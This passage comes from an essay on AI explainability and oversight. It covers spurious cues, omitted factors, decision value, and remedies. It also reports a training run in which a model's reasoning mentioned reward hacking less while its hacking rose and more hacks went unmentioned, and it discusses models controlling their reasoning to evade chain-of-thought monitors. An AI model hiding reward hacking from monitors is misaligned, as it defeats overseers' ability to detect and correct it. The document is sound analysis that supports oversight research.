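An explanation can also mislead under familiar conditions if it leaves out the fault the overseer is looking for. Many such faults are spurious cues, patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to it. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images instead of their medical content, and grants that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed this. The word is visible and in one place, so a heatmap can highlight it.

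Other cues are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal the cues to someone who did not know what to look for. They tried methods that measure a model's use of named concepts, methods that rank the training examples behind a prediction, and attributions.

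None of these methods worked well when the cue was unknown, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not. An overseer could therefore approve a faulty model or reject a sound one.

Heatmaps probably have trouble revealing that a network relies on blur because they show where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. If a network recognizes dogs partly by how sharply they stand out from a blurred background, a heatmap may highlight the dog, just as it would for a network that recognizes ears and fur. Someone who already suspected blur could test for it by sharpening the background, but the heatmap gives no reason to suspect it.

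Overseers sometimes need to know what a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission if the model itself were readable, but not from a list of the reasons for a high or low score, because the list would include only factors that COMPAS uses. A judge who assumed that the score already reflected the crime's seriousness would fail to allow for it.

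In the pneumonia model, too, the hospital most needed to see the strange effect of asthma. Omissions can also be deliberate. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in 2020 that misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust in a black-box model.

### Training that changes the explanation

Training can make a language model's written reasoning less faithful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledge that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and warn that developers' decisions could make the reasoning less informative.

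Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model changed as follows:

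| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, although it wrote far less about hacking.

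Google also looked at a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

Avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which could make the reasoning less useful to overseers. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could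 increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect indicators but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Developers may also learn of such an ability only after they release a model. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

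### When a loss of faithfulness changes a decision

None of these errors necessarily leads to a bad decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to work out which ones do. They describe a decision by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff u(a, s) of taking action a when the state is s. The best average payoff for someone who sees a piece of information V is

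R_V = the average, over the possible values of V, of the highest expected payoff that any action offers given that value

The value of the information is R_V minus the best payoff without it.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while no biopsy has a payoff of 0.5 either way. The expected payoff of a biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, so the doctor should order one whenever that probability is above 50%.

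The framework of Guo and colleagues implies, though they do not say so, that a loss of faithfulness matters for a given decision if it leads the overseer to choose a worse action. Suppose the true probability of disease is 90%, but an incomplete explanation leads the doctor to estimate 70%. The doctor still orders the biopsy, so the error does not change the expected payoff. If the true probability is 55% and the doctor estimates 45%, the error is smaller, but it crosses the threshold for ordering a biopsy. The patient goes without one, and the expected payoff falls by 0.05. If the true probability were 90%, the same estimate of 45% would lower the expected payoff by 0.40.

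They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation computed only from the case and the model's prediction, because it contains no new information. Real people can benefit because they don't fully use the information they already have. An explanation's effect on decisions therefore depends on its readers as well as its accuracy, and even a perfectly faithful one may not help. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people working with AI, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

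Even an unfaithful explanation can improve people's accuracy. In an earlier experiment, later reanalyzed, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance. People were poor at this task on their own, so any highlighting may have helped by making them follow the model more often. Following it more often would be harmful in cases where the model was wrong.

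Guo and colleagues also tried their method on an audit of two small language models, only one of which had been trained on toxic comments. The auditor had to identify which model it was looking at from the input and one to five SAE features. Three features contained nearly all the information needed to decide, although they describe the model's activations very incompletely. The auditor did not use that information fully, since its accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and by 4 with five. The auditor was another language model, so the result does not show how well people would do.

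The method works only if the overseer can list the possible states and collect cases where the true state is known. An overseer can't list a problem that nobody has thought of. When the real payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of them. The same explanation may also serve several decisions. The list of three reasons could be good enough for a regulator checking whether the bank considers defaults, but it would mislead the applicant about how to get a loan.

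### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to show how much an explanation leaves out. The bank could also tell the loan applicant that eighteen other problems contributed 3.6 points. If the bank refuses loans at 3 points, the applicant would then know that fixing the three listed problems won't be enough. Error nodes similarly show how much an attribution graph leaves out.

Even if an overseer knows that an explanation omits only a small part of the model's computation, they can't tell whether that part includes a spurious cue. The size of the omitted part also can't be calculated for every kind of explanation. Written reasoning has no error term, and Google could count unmentioned hacks only because it could recognize hacking in the solutions themselves.

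Sullivan recommends telling readers that an explanation is an idealization and testing whether they understand its limits. One could also give them several explanations that simplify the model in different ways, just as chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each is useful for different questions. Using several methods may also make deception harder. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that disagree, and Sullivan warns that several at once may confuse people outside technical teams.

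Overseers can also check individual claims by changing what an explanation says was important or unimportant and rerunning the model. This catches confabulated reasons and omissions that affect the decision. Sullivan's elimination test works this way, but it must be repeated for every decision. Eighteen omitted features have 262,144 possible combinations, though for the loan model it is enough to remove all eighteen at once, because each problem only adds points. In a model whose features interact, removing all of them could leave the decision unchanged even though removing one would reverse it.

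Such checks require someone to know what to change. They work for a claim like "this applicant was refused because of a default", but it is less clear how to test a claim that a model intends to deceive. The altered cases may also be unrealistic, as LIME's can be. And a check on the stated reasons can show that they affected the decision without revealing unstated reasons that also did.

Another remedy is to test explanations on data that differs from the data used to fit them. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post**"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that correct predictions in new situations are among the best evidence for a scientific theory, and that AI researchers rarely make them. It gives the example of Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimeters long and predicted that Madagascar had a moth able to reach the bottom. Scientists found the moth more than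 four decades later.

An explanation can be tested by using it to predict the model's behavior under conditions that played no part in building the explanation, and then running the model. The tester still has to choose those conditions. One-hot attention passed Friedman and colleagues' tests on new bracket patterns but failed on deeper nesting, so someone who had tried only the new patterns would have judged it reliable. The safest choice is to test the conditions in which people will use the model, but developers often don't know all of them in advance.
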